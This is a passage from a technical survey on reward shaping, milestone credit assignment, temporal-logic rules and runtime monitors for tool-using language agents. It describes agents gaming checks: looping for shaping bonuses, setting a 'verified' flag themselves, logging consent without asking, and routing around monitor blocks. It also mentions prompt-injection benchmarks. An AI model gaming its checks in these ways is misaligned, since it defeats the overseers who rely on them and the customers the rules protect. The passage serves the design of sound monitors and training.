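Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids such loops. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the closer the state seems to the goal. For moving from s to s′, the agent receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

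[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every later state except the last, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of all final states to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a run that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total depends only on the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

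Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who uses another form therefore needs to know something more about the particular environment.

The table applies four kinds of bonus to the example with the loop. For the two that use a potential, Φ is 1 at the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else.

| Bonus | Loop for ever | Go on to the goal |
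|---|---|---|
| 1 at every entry | 5.26 | 4.65 |
| 1 at the first entry only | 1.00 | 4.65 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.00 | 3.65 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount | 0.53 | 3.75 |

In the third row, the agent gains 0.9 when it enters the checkpoint and loses 1 when it leaves one step later. Discounted by one step, that loss is also worth 0.9, so each trip round the loop earns nothing overall. Without γ, each trip earns 0.1. That isn't enough to make looping better than reaching the goal here, but the guarantee no longer holds.

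For a task with several checkpoints, the potential can depend on how many the agent has passed. Klassen describes an experiment from the 1999 paper in which an agent must pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals achieved and t is the estimated number of steps to reach the goal directly. The formula divides t into five equal legs and places the agent halfway through its current one. The state must record which flags the agent has collected, because the agent's position alone doesn't show this.

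If the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, its benefit must come from speeding up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials as its value estimates.

### Guidance for landmarks, conditions for rules

The guarantee also means that a potential-based bonus can't make an agent follow a rule when breaking it earns more. Suppose a refund is worth 5 to the agent and the payments system pays anyone. Without verification, the refund arrives after two steps and is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05. Verifying first adds a step and reduces the value to 3.65. A potential-based bonus for verification shifts both totals by the same amount, so the best policy still skips the check. This kind of bonus suits landmarks, which the agent has to reach anyway.

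Adding a reward of 1 for the first verification changes the best policy. If verification comes after one step, the compliant route is now worth 0.9 + 3.65 = 4.55, more than the 4.05 for skipping it. But a large enough reward for the refund would still make skipping verification the better option. If the refund were worth 50, skipping would earn 40.5 and verifying would earn 37.4, so the agent would go back to issuing refunds without verification. The bonus would have to exceed 4.5 to prevent this.

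One-off bonuses can also fail to reflect the order of events. In trace A, the agent verifies the customer, confirms eligibility, pays the refund and sends the notice, while in trace C it pays the refund first. Both traces pass four checkpoints in four steps, so they receive the same total reward if every checkpoint carries the same bonus. If the refund carries a larger bonus than the other three, trace C receives more than trace A because the larger bonus comes sooner.

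A designer who wants an agent to learn a rule, such as verifying the customer before issuing a refund, should therefore reward the refund only if the agent has already verified the customer. This changes the task rather than adding guidance to it, and it requires keeping track of which checkpoints the agent has passed, which a small automaton can do.

### Comparing runs that reached the same milestone

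Language agents face a severe version of the sparse-reward problem. A common training method called GRPO has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's final reward with the group's average. Every action in an attempt then gets the same credit. If an agent finds the right object, picks it up, heats it and puts it in the wrong place, GRPO discourages all four actions equally.

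In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this wastes. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Between 39% and 47% of the runs reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and received the same zero reward from GRPO as runs that achieved nothing. At the peak, over 40% of the actions that recurred in the same state received positive credit in one run and negative in another.

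Their method, BEACON, assigns credit in four steps:

1. It cuts each run into segments that end where the agent achieves a milestone.
2. Each action in a completed segment earns a reward that shrinks by 5% for every step between the action and the milestone. An action ten steps before the milestone earns about 60% of the full amount. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing.
3. It compares each action's reward with the average for that segment among runs that reached the same milestone, so a mistake later in the run doesn't count against it.
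4. It adds this score to the usual GRPO score for the whole run.

On the longest ALFWorld tasks, BEACON succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. Across all ALFWorld tasks, their success rates were 91.4% and 72.8%. BEACON also did better on WebShop, a simulated online shop (75.6% to 56.8%), and on ScienceWorld, a set of virtual experiments (45.3% to 21.1%).

The figure for long tasks is less general than it sounds. It is identical to the figure for one of ALFWorld's six task types, in which the agent handles two objects. The researchers used one random seed and 128 evaluation samples across all six types, so the figure probably rests on a few dozen runs at most. The baseline may also have been weak. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists GRPO at 71.4% on the same task type, which would make the gap about 21 points rather than 39.

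The experiments in which Wang, Yan and colleagues removed parts of the method are more informative. When they cut the runs at random positions instead of at milestones, success over all ALFWorld tasks fell from 91.4% to 74.2%, barely above GRPO. When the detector missed half of the milestones, success was still 82.8%. So most of the gain over GRPO comes from cutting at milestones, and an incomplete list of them is still useful for training, although an audit needs a complete one.

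Removing the score for the whole run reduced success the most, to 23.4% on ALFWorld. The researchers attribute this to the agent learning actions that achieve milestones but lead to failure later. This is the handover problem again, because a score for one segment does not reflect the condition in which the agent finishes it. On WebShop, where milestones are more closely tied to success, the success rate after the same change was 67.9%.

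### Milestones from a larger model

Wang, Gooding and colleagues, whose subgoal planner is described above, also developed a training method called MiRA. Gemini-2.5-Pro writes the subgoals for each web task and later checks which ones a run achieved. The system turns these checks into a progress score between 0 and 1. If an agent completes the first of three subgoals at step 4 and the second at step 8, its progress at step 6 is halfway between one third and two thirds, or 0.5. A second network learns to predict this score from the run so far, and the agent gets extra reward when the prediction rises and loses reward when it falls.

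The March 2026 version of the paper reports that MiRA raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks. A revised version from November, *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, lets us estimate how much of that gain came from milestones. Imitating example runs brought the model to 30.9% before any reinforcement learning. WebRL, an earlier method without milestones, took the same model to 35.1% with a matched training budget. The fairest estimate of what MiRA added is therefore 7.9 percentage points, or about 13 tasks. On the full set of 812 tasks, MiRA's lead over WebRL was 6.4 points.

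In March, Wang, Gooding and colleagues wrote that milestones used strictly as auxiliary rewards were guaranteed not to bias the agent against the real objective. They withdrew this claim in the November version. The 1999 proof doesn't apply to MiRA because its bonus is the difference in predicted progress without the discount, as in the last row of the table above, and because the method estimates the value of the final outcome separately. Giving the bonus too much weight lowered the success rate.

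The subgoals were also imperfect. Of the runs that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded at the task, but only 60% of successful runs had completed every subgoal. In the other 40%, either the agent found a valid route that avoided a subgoal or the checker failed to detect one that the agent had completed. A rule that rejected runs with a missing subgoal would have rejected all of these successful runs. The subgoals were still good enough to use as training hints, because the share completed predicted success fairly well.

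### Milestones inferred from success

MileGPO builds on an earlier method, GraphGPO, and needs neither a detector nor a larger model. GraphGPO merges a group of runs into one graph of states and credits each action according to how close it brings the agent to a successful ending. Actions from the same state often tie. Qian and colleagues found that 54.4% of pairs of such actions in ALFWorld, and 72.7% in WebShop, received identical credit. With MileGPO, they tried to break the ties by treating states that successful runs visited as candidate milestones.

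Counting every candidate equally made the agent worse on ALFWorld, where it succeeded on 89.7% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 91.5% for GraphGPO. A successful run passes through many states unrelated to its success, such as a cupboard the agent opened by mistake, and the method rewarded the agent for returning to them.

The full method adds two filters. The first gives more weight to states associated with success. If four of eight runs succeed, but three of the four that visit a certain state do, the success rate for that state is 25 percentage points above the overall rate. The weight also depends on how many successful runs visit the state and how well connected it is in the graph. This filter alone brought the agent's success rate to 90.9%, still just below GraphGPO's. The second filter tests whether entering the state brought the agent closer to the goal, and whether that move led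 to success more often than other moves from the same starting point. With both filters, the success rate reached 94.6%.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus doesn't preserve the best policy, because it counts increases in potential and ignores decreases. In the earlier example, the agent would earn 0.9 each time it entered the checkpoint and lose nothing for leaving. The loop would be worth 4.74 and the route to the goal 4.55, so the agent would again do better by looping. MileGPO is partly protected against this because it also scores whole runs and limits their length.

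### Who supplies the signal

BEACON had the easiest access to milestones. ScienceWorld's output includes completed subgoals, so the detector only has to read them. ALFWorld returns text after every action, and the detector searches it for phrases that report a successful pick-up or a heated object. In WebShop, the detector checks for page changes that lead towards the right product. Wang, Yan and colleagues point out that writing these detectors still requires enough knowledge of each environment, and that many environments may offer no such signals. MiRA needs calls to a large model to produce its signal, while MileGPO uses only the final reward but needs many runs of the same task.

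A refund agent's environment would already supply some signals, because the payments database records every refund and the message log records every notice. But if the payments system pays anyone and the reward checks only the final records, runs that skip the required verification succeed as often as runs that include it. A method that looks for states associated with success would then not favour verification, however many runs it learned from.

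## Writing order and prohibition in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for rules about sequences of events, such as "verify the customer before paying a refund." Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, and researchers now use it to monitor, block and train AI agents. A designer can write a whole checkpoint specification as one LTL formula, and software can turn it into a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress.

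### The operators

An LTL formula starts from propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each step of a trace. The refund task needs four: *verified*, *eligible*, *refunded* and *told*. Each is true whenever the matching checkpoint's condition holds in the current state. The formula combines them using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators that refer to time:

- **F p** ("eventually p"): p is true now or at some later step.
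- **G p** ("always p"): p is true now and at every later step.
- **p U q** ("p until q"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- **X p** ("next p"): p is true at the next step.

Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end, but an agent's run is finite. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore uses a version for finite traces, in which "later" means no later than the last step. Its system, ContrAgent, checks an agent's tool calls against formulas in this version of the logic.

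### Two ways to write "verify, then refund"

A natural first attempt is

F(verified ∧ F refunded).

This means that the customer is verified at some step and a refund is on record at that step or later. Trace A satisfies the formula, but so does trace C, in which the agent pays the refund before verifying the customer. When the agent verifies the customer at step 2 of trace C, the refund from step 1 is still in the database, so both parts of the formula are true. The mistake is using *refunded*, which describes a lasting record, to represent the moment of payment.

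The correct formula rules out a refund in the meantime:

¬refunded U verified.

In trace C, *refunded* becomes true at step 1 while *verified* is still false. The formula fails there, and no later action by the agent can make the trace satisfy it.

A designer could instead define a proposition *paid* that is true only at the step when money moves. F(verified ∧ F paid) then rejects trace C, but it still accepts a run in which the agent pays, verifies the customer and then pays again, because the second payment follows the verification. Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues use to test each proposed tool call, has separate commands for the two ideas. "Seq" requires two calls to occur somewhere in the right order. A security rule needs "Before", which requires every call of one kind to have an earlier call of the other.

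An "until" formula also requires its second condition to come true eventually. So ¬refunded U verified fails a run in which the agent rightly turns away a customer it could not verify. Where that outcome is acceptable, the designer can write

(¬refunded U verified) ∨ G ¬refunded,

which is the form that Xiao and colleagues use for "refund only after a policy check". It accepts a run in which the agent does nothing at all, so a designer who wants the refund paid must add F refunded.

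Both versions allow verification and refund to appear at the same step. The definition of a checkpoint specification required a strictly earlier time, which corresponds to ¬refunded U (verified ∧ ¬refunded). With one such clause for each arrow in the order graph, the full refund specification is

(¬refunded U (verified ∧ ¬refunded)) ∧ (¬refunded U (eligible ∧ ¬refunded)) ∧ (¬told U (refunded ∧ ¬told)) ∧ F told.

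The first three checkpoints need no "eventually" clauses of their own, because the "until" clauses already require them.

### Prohibitions, and the limits of the flag

To forbid an event, the designer combines "always" and "not". Let *leaked* be true at any step where the agent sends customer data to an outside address. The clause G ¬leaked rejects trace E, which every earlier check accepted.

| Trace | F(verified ∧ F refunded) | ¬refunded U verified | G ¬leaked |
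|---|---|---|---|
| A: compliant | True | True | True |
| B: compliant, first two steps swapped | True | True | True |
| C: pays before verifying | True | **False** | True |
| D: agent sets the flag itself | True | True | True |
| E: leaks customer data | True | True | **False** |

Trace D satisfies every formula in the table, and no formula over the *verified* flag can accept trace A and reject D. Whether a trace satisfies a formula depends only on when the formula's propositions are true, and in both traces *verified* is false at the start and true from step 1 onwards. The same holds for formulas that also use the other three checkpoints, since those become true at the same steps in both traces.

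The designer therefore has to change the proposition. Kamath and colleagues' rule for opening a customer's order requires an earlier call to the tool that looks up customers by email, an output other than "user not found", and a match between the customer ID it returned and the owner of the order. An agent can't meet those conditions by writing a "verified" flag into a record.

### From a formula to an automaton

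Software can compile any finite-trace formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trace one step at a time and moves according to which propositions are true. Take the two-checkpoint formula

(¬refunded U (verified ∧ ¬refunded)) ∧ F refunded.

Its automaton has four states, and it accepts a trace that ends in "Done".

| Current state | No refund, flag not set | No refund, flag set | Refund on record |
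|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | Verified | Failed |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Done |
| Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

On trace A, the automaton moves to "Verified" at step 1, stays there while the agent confirms eligibility, and moves to "Done" at step 3. On trace C, it moves to "Failed" at step 1 and stays there. If the flag lapses after verification, the automaton stays in "Verified", which matches the rule that only first times count.

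For a longer specification, the automaton needs one state for each set of passed checkpoints that the order graph allows, plus a "Failed" state if the specification constrains the order. The full refund task needs seven states. Ten checkpoints need 12 states if they form a single chain, but 1,024 if the agent can pass them in any order. ContrAgent avoids building the whole automaton by keeping the part of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy and rewriting it after each event.

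### Reward machines and the product with the environment

To train an agent with this automaton, a designer can attach a reward to its moves. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a set of final states, a rule for moving between states and a rule for assigning rewards. The refund machine gives a reward of 1 for the move from "Verified" to "Done" and 0 for any other move. In the paper's running example, a robot gets a reward for delivering coffee to an office only if it has already collected the coffee, and the run ends without reward if it breaks a decoration on the way.

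Training then takes place in the product of the environment and the machine, where each state is a pair (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves from s to s′.
2. A labelling function determines which propositions are now true.
3. The machine uses those truth values to move from u to u′ and pay the reward.
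4. The agent chooses its next action from the pair (s′, u′).

Combining an environment of 1,000 states with a four-state machine gives a product with up to 4,000 states. But the reward then depends only on the current pair of environment and machine states, the action and the next pair, so standard learning algorithms work unchanged.

Without u, a reward can't express order in general. Suppose the "verified" flag clears when the customer's session expires, but the shop still honours the earlier check. An agent that verified the customer before the session expired and an agent that never did may then face identical records. A reward based on the current state, action and next state must be the same for both agents' refunds. The designer wants a total reward of 0 for verification alone, 0 for an unverified refund and 1 for a refund after verification. But this kind of reward can only add the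 amount for verification to the amount for the refund, so if both amounts are 0, the total is also 0. The reward machine is in "Verified" for the first agent and "Start" for the second, so it can reward their refunds differently.

If the flag never clears, the records themselves preserve the history needed to check the order. Only a violation produces the state "refunded but not verified", so penalizing that state would catch trace C at step 1.

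A reward machine with a single state can reproduce any reward that depends only on the latest transition. But reward machines have finite memory, so they can't count without limit. ContrAgent handles rules such as "at most two transfers" with counters outside the automaton.

Because the designer wrote the machine, the training program has access to all of it, and Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to help the agent learn more from each step. After one real move in the environment, the program computes the reward that move would have earned from every machine state, much as hindsight relabelling computes the reward under another goal. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine's states for reward shaping.

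A prohibition can change how an agent should reach a checkpoint. Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, give a simulated robot the formula

F(button ∧ X F cylinder) ∧ G ¬blue,

meaning "go to a button and then to a cylinder, and never enter a blue region". A robot that has learned only to take the shortest path to each object may cut through a blue region. Their method therefore trains basic skills that keep track of whether the robot has entered such a region on the way. It converts the formula into a reward machine, picks a combination of skills for each machine state and can attempt the new task without further training.

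### What the different languages can express

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. By that standard, reward machines and LTL can each express a task that the other can't. The same is true when either is compared with any of three other formalisms, including long-run average reward.

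A reward machine can give a reward of 3 for one outcome and 1 for another, whereas a formula ranks policies only by their probability of satisfying it. A formula also treats reaching a goal late the same as reaching it early, while a reward machine with discounting usually gives a higher return for reaching it early. The comparison includes formalisms that can express everything below them, but its authors suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

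For checkpoints on finite runs, the choice between the two languages matters less than this result suggests. A designer can write the rule as a formula, compile it into an automaton and attach rewards to the automaton. If the automaton gives a reward of 1 when a run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and rewards aren't discounted, the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula.

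### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

A formula can describe a task exactly without any guarantee that an agent can learn to satisfy it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which formulas an agent can learn to satisfy in an unknown environment. They required an algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − δ, finds a policy within ε of the best possible probability of satisfying the formula. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that this is possible if and only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether it satisfies the formula.

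"Eventually reach h" fails that test. In their example, an agent stands in state g and has two actions. One leads to the goal h with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The other leads to q instead, also with probability p. The agent doesn't know which action is which. If it did, it could reach h with certainty by repeating the right one.

Over N tries, the chance that the agent ever leaves g is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 10,000 tries and p equal to one in a million, this chance is at most about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the agent has learned nothing and has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it never reaches the goal. More practice doesn't solve the problem, because for any N there is an environment where p is small enough to cause the same problem. "Never reach q" has the same difficulty.

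A deadline removes this problem. If the agent must reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the right action succeeds only about 0.01% of the time, so a wrong guess barely lowers its chance of success. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent can find the right action in a manageable number of tries. An agent with a fixed step limit already has such a deadline.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but agents may still learn "eventually" tasks in practice, and Yang and colleagues note that extra assumptions about the environment can restore a guarantee. Many methods change the objective instead. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several that convert a formula into an automaton with extra settings to tune. The best policy for the automaton is guaranteed to match the best policy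 for the formula only when those settings reach a limit that is unattainable in real training. The translation can also be wrong. A 2014 method used an automaton to give rewards, and other researchers found counterexamples to it in 2019.

### Checking a run before it ends

Runtime monitoring means checking a trace against a formula while the agent is still working. After each step, the monitor determines whether every possible continuation would violate the formula, every one would satisfy it, or the outcome is still open. How early it can reach a definite verdict depends on the formula.

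| Rule | Earliest definite violation | Earliest definite success |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬leaked | The first leak | The end of the run |
| (¬refunded U verified) ∨ G ¬refunded | A refund before verification | Verification |
| F told | The end of the run | The notice to the customer |
| G(paid → F confirmed) | The end of the run | The end of the run |

A monitor can therefore block a forbidden call before it runs. If approval has been given but the refund limit is $42, ContrAgent rejects a proposed $50 refund before the tool pays it. ContrAgent can't reject a run for failing to confirm a refund while the agent still has time to confirm it. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any outstanding obligation and records a violation only if the agent still doesn't meet it.

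Well before language-model agents existed, companies used conformance checking, which compares the event log of a business process with a model of how the process should run. DECLARE, a language from 2007, builds such models from temporal-logic constraints. Its standard patterns include "precedence", under which a refund may happen only after a check, and "response", under which a notice must follow every refund. Anything the constraints don't rule out is allowed, so employees can vary their route, as an agent can under a checkpoint specification. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) names DECLARE as the direct motivation for its language for agents.

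### Scoring, blocking and training with AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez give each constraint κᵢ a weight wᵢ and define the compliance of a trace as

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints).

If an ordering rule has weight 3 and two other rules have weight 1 each, a run that breaks only the ordering rule scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The designer chooses the weights, so a run can still score high while breaking the most important rule.

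The experiments tested seven models on procedures with up to 50 required tool calls, using made-up tools that perform simple arithmetic. In one setting, no monitor intervened. In "block and warn", the monitor blocked a call that violated a constraint and explained why, but let it through if the model repeated it with the same arguments. The strictest setting ended the run after three violations of the same constraint.

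| Model | No intervention | Block and warn | Stop after three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |

Block and warn raised compliance for five of the seven models and lowered it for the two that started with the highest scores. Answer accuracy rose by only about two percentage points on average. Ordering was by far the hardest part of the procedures. Without intervention, the models passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on overall sequence, but at least 86% of the checks on how often they called each tool.

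The same score can serve as a training reward because it gives partial credit. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 short examples. On 39 tasks with procedures it had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 7.7% (3 tasks) to 46.2% (18 tasks), and compliance rose from 62.8% to 80.3%. Accuracy rose by about the same amount on 39 other tasks with unfamiliar tool names, which suggests that the model had learned something about following procedures.

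Half of the training reward was for compliance, a quarter for correct answers and a quarter for similarity to a reference trace, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the formulas. The trained model still scored zero on procedures that combined nested loops with branches.

### What happens after a block

Agent-C intervenes earlier than AgentLTL, while the model is still writing a tool call. It translates the rules and the trace so far into first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether any compliant continuation exists. If none does, Agent-C makes the model rewrite the call. It can go back to a single wrong argument with open models, but requests a new call from closed ones.

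Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, Yao and colleagues' simulated support desks. On the retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93.0% of runs without Agent-C and 100% with it. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, the figure rose from 37.7% to 100%. The 100% follows from the design, since Agent-C lets no violating call through. It doesn't measure whether the rules were translated correctly or whether any were left out.

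The share of tasks that agents completed both correctly and within the rules also rose, from 76.5% to 80.5% for Sonnet and from 25.5% to 53.3% for Qwen. This share can rise even if the agent finishes no more tasks than before. In 17 retail scenarios where a simulated customer pressed for something forbidden, Sonnet did what the customer wanted in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. The extra checking made Qwen's runs about 44% longer.

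Xiao and colleagues also found that blocking need not stop legitimate work. They tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, from banking to hotels. An unsupervised agent completed 91% of the tasks that the procedures allowed but correctly refused only 32% of those they forbade. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. When the procedures were put in the agent's prompt instead, it correctly refused 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of allowed ones, because it refused too many of them.

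*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports a much less favourable result. In one study, also on τ-bench, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The response to a blocked call probably explains part of the difference. Agent-C steers the model towards a compliant call, and ContrAgent returns an instruction such as "call check_policy first". In the AgentLTL experiment, ending runs early left three models less compliant than no intervention. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very low in certainty, so none of these figures should be taken as typical.

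### What it costs to define the propositions

All of these systems need someone to turn the rules into formulas and the agent's activity into propositions, and both jobs are harder than running the monitor.

Language models can help write the formulas. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy for Agent-C, the result contained some unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B performed exactly as well with it as with the hand-written rules. This test covered only one short policy and one agent. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. That figure doesn't transfer directly to temporal logic, but it is a good reason for a person to check the output. ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language for that purpose.

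Even a correct formula is of little use if the trace lacks the facts it refers to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two security benchmarks through an existing monitor. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, and STAC builds attacks from tool calls that each look harmless. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs, a false-alarm rate far too high for automatic blocking.

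Three separately built monitors gave identical verdicts on STAC, so the logic wasn't at fault. The problem was that the AgentDojo runs have only one user message each, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. In those runs, "no risky action without an earlier approval" becomes "no risky action", which a list of keywords could check equally well. In τ-bench, where the user takes part throughout, 52.5% of runs contain a clear permission before the agent changes anything.

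A rule based on facts recorded in the traces worked better. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "no transfer without approval" with "no transfer to a payee who is absent from earlier account records". False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The harmless set had only 25 runs, but false alarms also fell across 700 runs by many models.

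Small errors in defining propositions can noticeably change the results. Kekatos and colleagues recognised approvals by searching tool names for terms such as "confirm" and "ack", short for "acknowledge", but "ack" also matched the names of tools for the chat program Slack. After they fixed this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Where tool calls already have a clear meaning, missing rules may matter more than misread events. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on 5,435 recorded runs that had broken a procedure, and it caught 75.1% of them. Its most influential proposition was whether the final action had succeeded, but giving it perfect information about this raised the share only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to rules that the library of formulas didn't cover.

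Customer consent is harder to capture. For rules that require a customer's confirmation, Kamath and colleagues added a tool whose only function is to record that the customer agreed. A formula can then require a call to this tool before a refund. But an agent that calls the tool without asking the customer satisfies the formula, just as the agent in trace D satisfies every formula over the flag.

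Violations of some rules can't be detected from the tool calls. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the STAC cases are harmful because of what a text says, or because the agent trusted the wrong information. A formula can include a proposition such as "the explanation was honest", but a person or another model then has to decide at each step whether it is true.

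## Judging steps instead of states: process supervision

In process supervision, people or a model judge and label each step of a run or a piece of reasoning. The labels are usually used to train a process reward model, which can then score new steps on its own. The alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final result.

Most of the research is on mathematics, where a step is a line or two of working. For an agent, a step might be a tool call and the reasoning that led to it.

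### From step labels to a single score

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write its solutions one step per line and paid people to label the steps. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if the case was unclear, such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid. They stopped at the first mistake. A reward model learned from these labels to predict the probability that each step was correct.

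Comparing whole solutions requires reducing each one's step scores to a single number, and there are several ways to do this. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives an estimate of the probability that every step is correct. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) studies two families of open reward models that need different rules. It takes the lowest step score for Qwen's model, because that model looks for the first error, and the last score for the Skywork models, because they estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed.

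One of the problems that Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers makes a good example. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than three times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to two solutions:

| Step | Sound solution | Score | Flawed solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The numerator is x and the denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.9 | The same | 0.9 |
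| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.9 | The same | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.9 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | x = 14 | 0.9 | x = 14 | 0.9 |
| **Product** | | 0.66 | | 0.15 |
| **Minimum** | | 0.9 | | 0.2 |
| **Last value** | | 0.9 | | 0.9 |

The flawed solution fails to double the 7. Its equation gives x = 7, but a second mistake cancels the first and produces the correct answer, 14. The product and the minimum both reveal the flaw. The last value doesn't, which is reasonable for a score that estimates success, because the final answer is right. A check of the final answer would also accept both solutions.

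Multiplying step scores favours short solutions. Ten sound steps scored at 0.9 each have a product of only 0.35, while their minimum is 0.9 and stays there however many such steps are added.

### How a step score differs from a checkpoint

A checkpoint tests whether a fact about the world holds, while a step score records a grader's judgement of whether a step looks right. Step scores can be useful where the checkpoints don't detect a problem. A grader reading trace E would probably object to the data leak, and a grader who sees that the agent in trace D set the "verified" flag itself can mark that step down.

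A grader that judges steps can only judge what it knows and notices, and the way an agent words a step may affect the score. An unusual but valid route may look unreasonable and be marked down, which is also a problem with exact matching. Sensible-looking steps also don't prove that the agent's actions took effect. If the refund tool fails silently and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, every step may look fine even though the payments database holds no refund.

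### What the early comparisons found

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school maths problems. Both led to similar final performance, but models trained with process supervision less often reached right answers through bad reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), far more human feedback and a harder problem set, MATH. They collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To test each reward model, they had it pick one solution from a large pool for each of 500 problems. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and contest maths, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

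Those two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them. Training on step labels again worked best. Training on the large model's labels for whole solutions also worked better than training on labels from a check of the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions like the flawed one above, which the answer check counts as correct.

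In all these experiments, Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately didn't use it to train the model that generated them.

### Are step labels necessary?

People have to write step labels, whereas a program can check a final answer with very little compute. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask how much more data a learner needs without step labels. They consider recorded runs of H steps each. Under process supervision, the record includes a reward for every step, while under outcome supervision it includes only the total, which doesn't show how much each step contributed.

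Their method recovers the missing rewards:

1. Take half of the runs and fit a function that assigns a reward to each state and action, so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible.
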